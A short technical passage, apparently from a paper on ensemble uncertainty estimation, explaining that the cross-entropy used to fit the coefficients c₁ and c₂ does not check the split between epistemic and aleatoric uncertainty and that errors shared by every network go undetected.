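The cross-entropy used to choose c₁ and c₂ compares only the averaged prediction with single labels, so it doesn't directly measure whether the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is right. The method also can't detect an error that every network makes. If all the networks give the same scores, f_m − f̄ is zero and c₂ has no effect.
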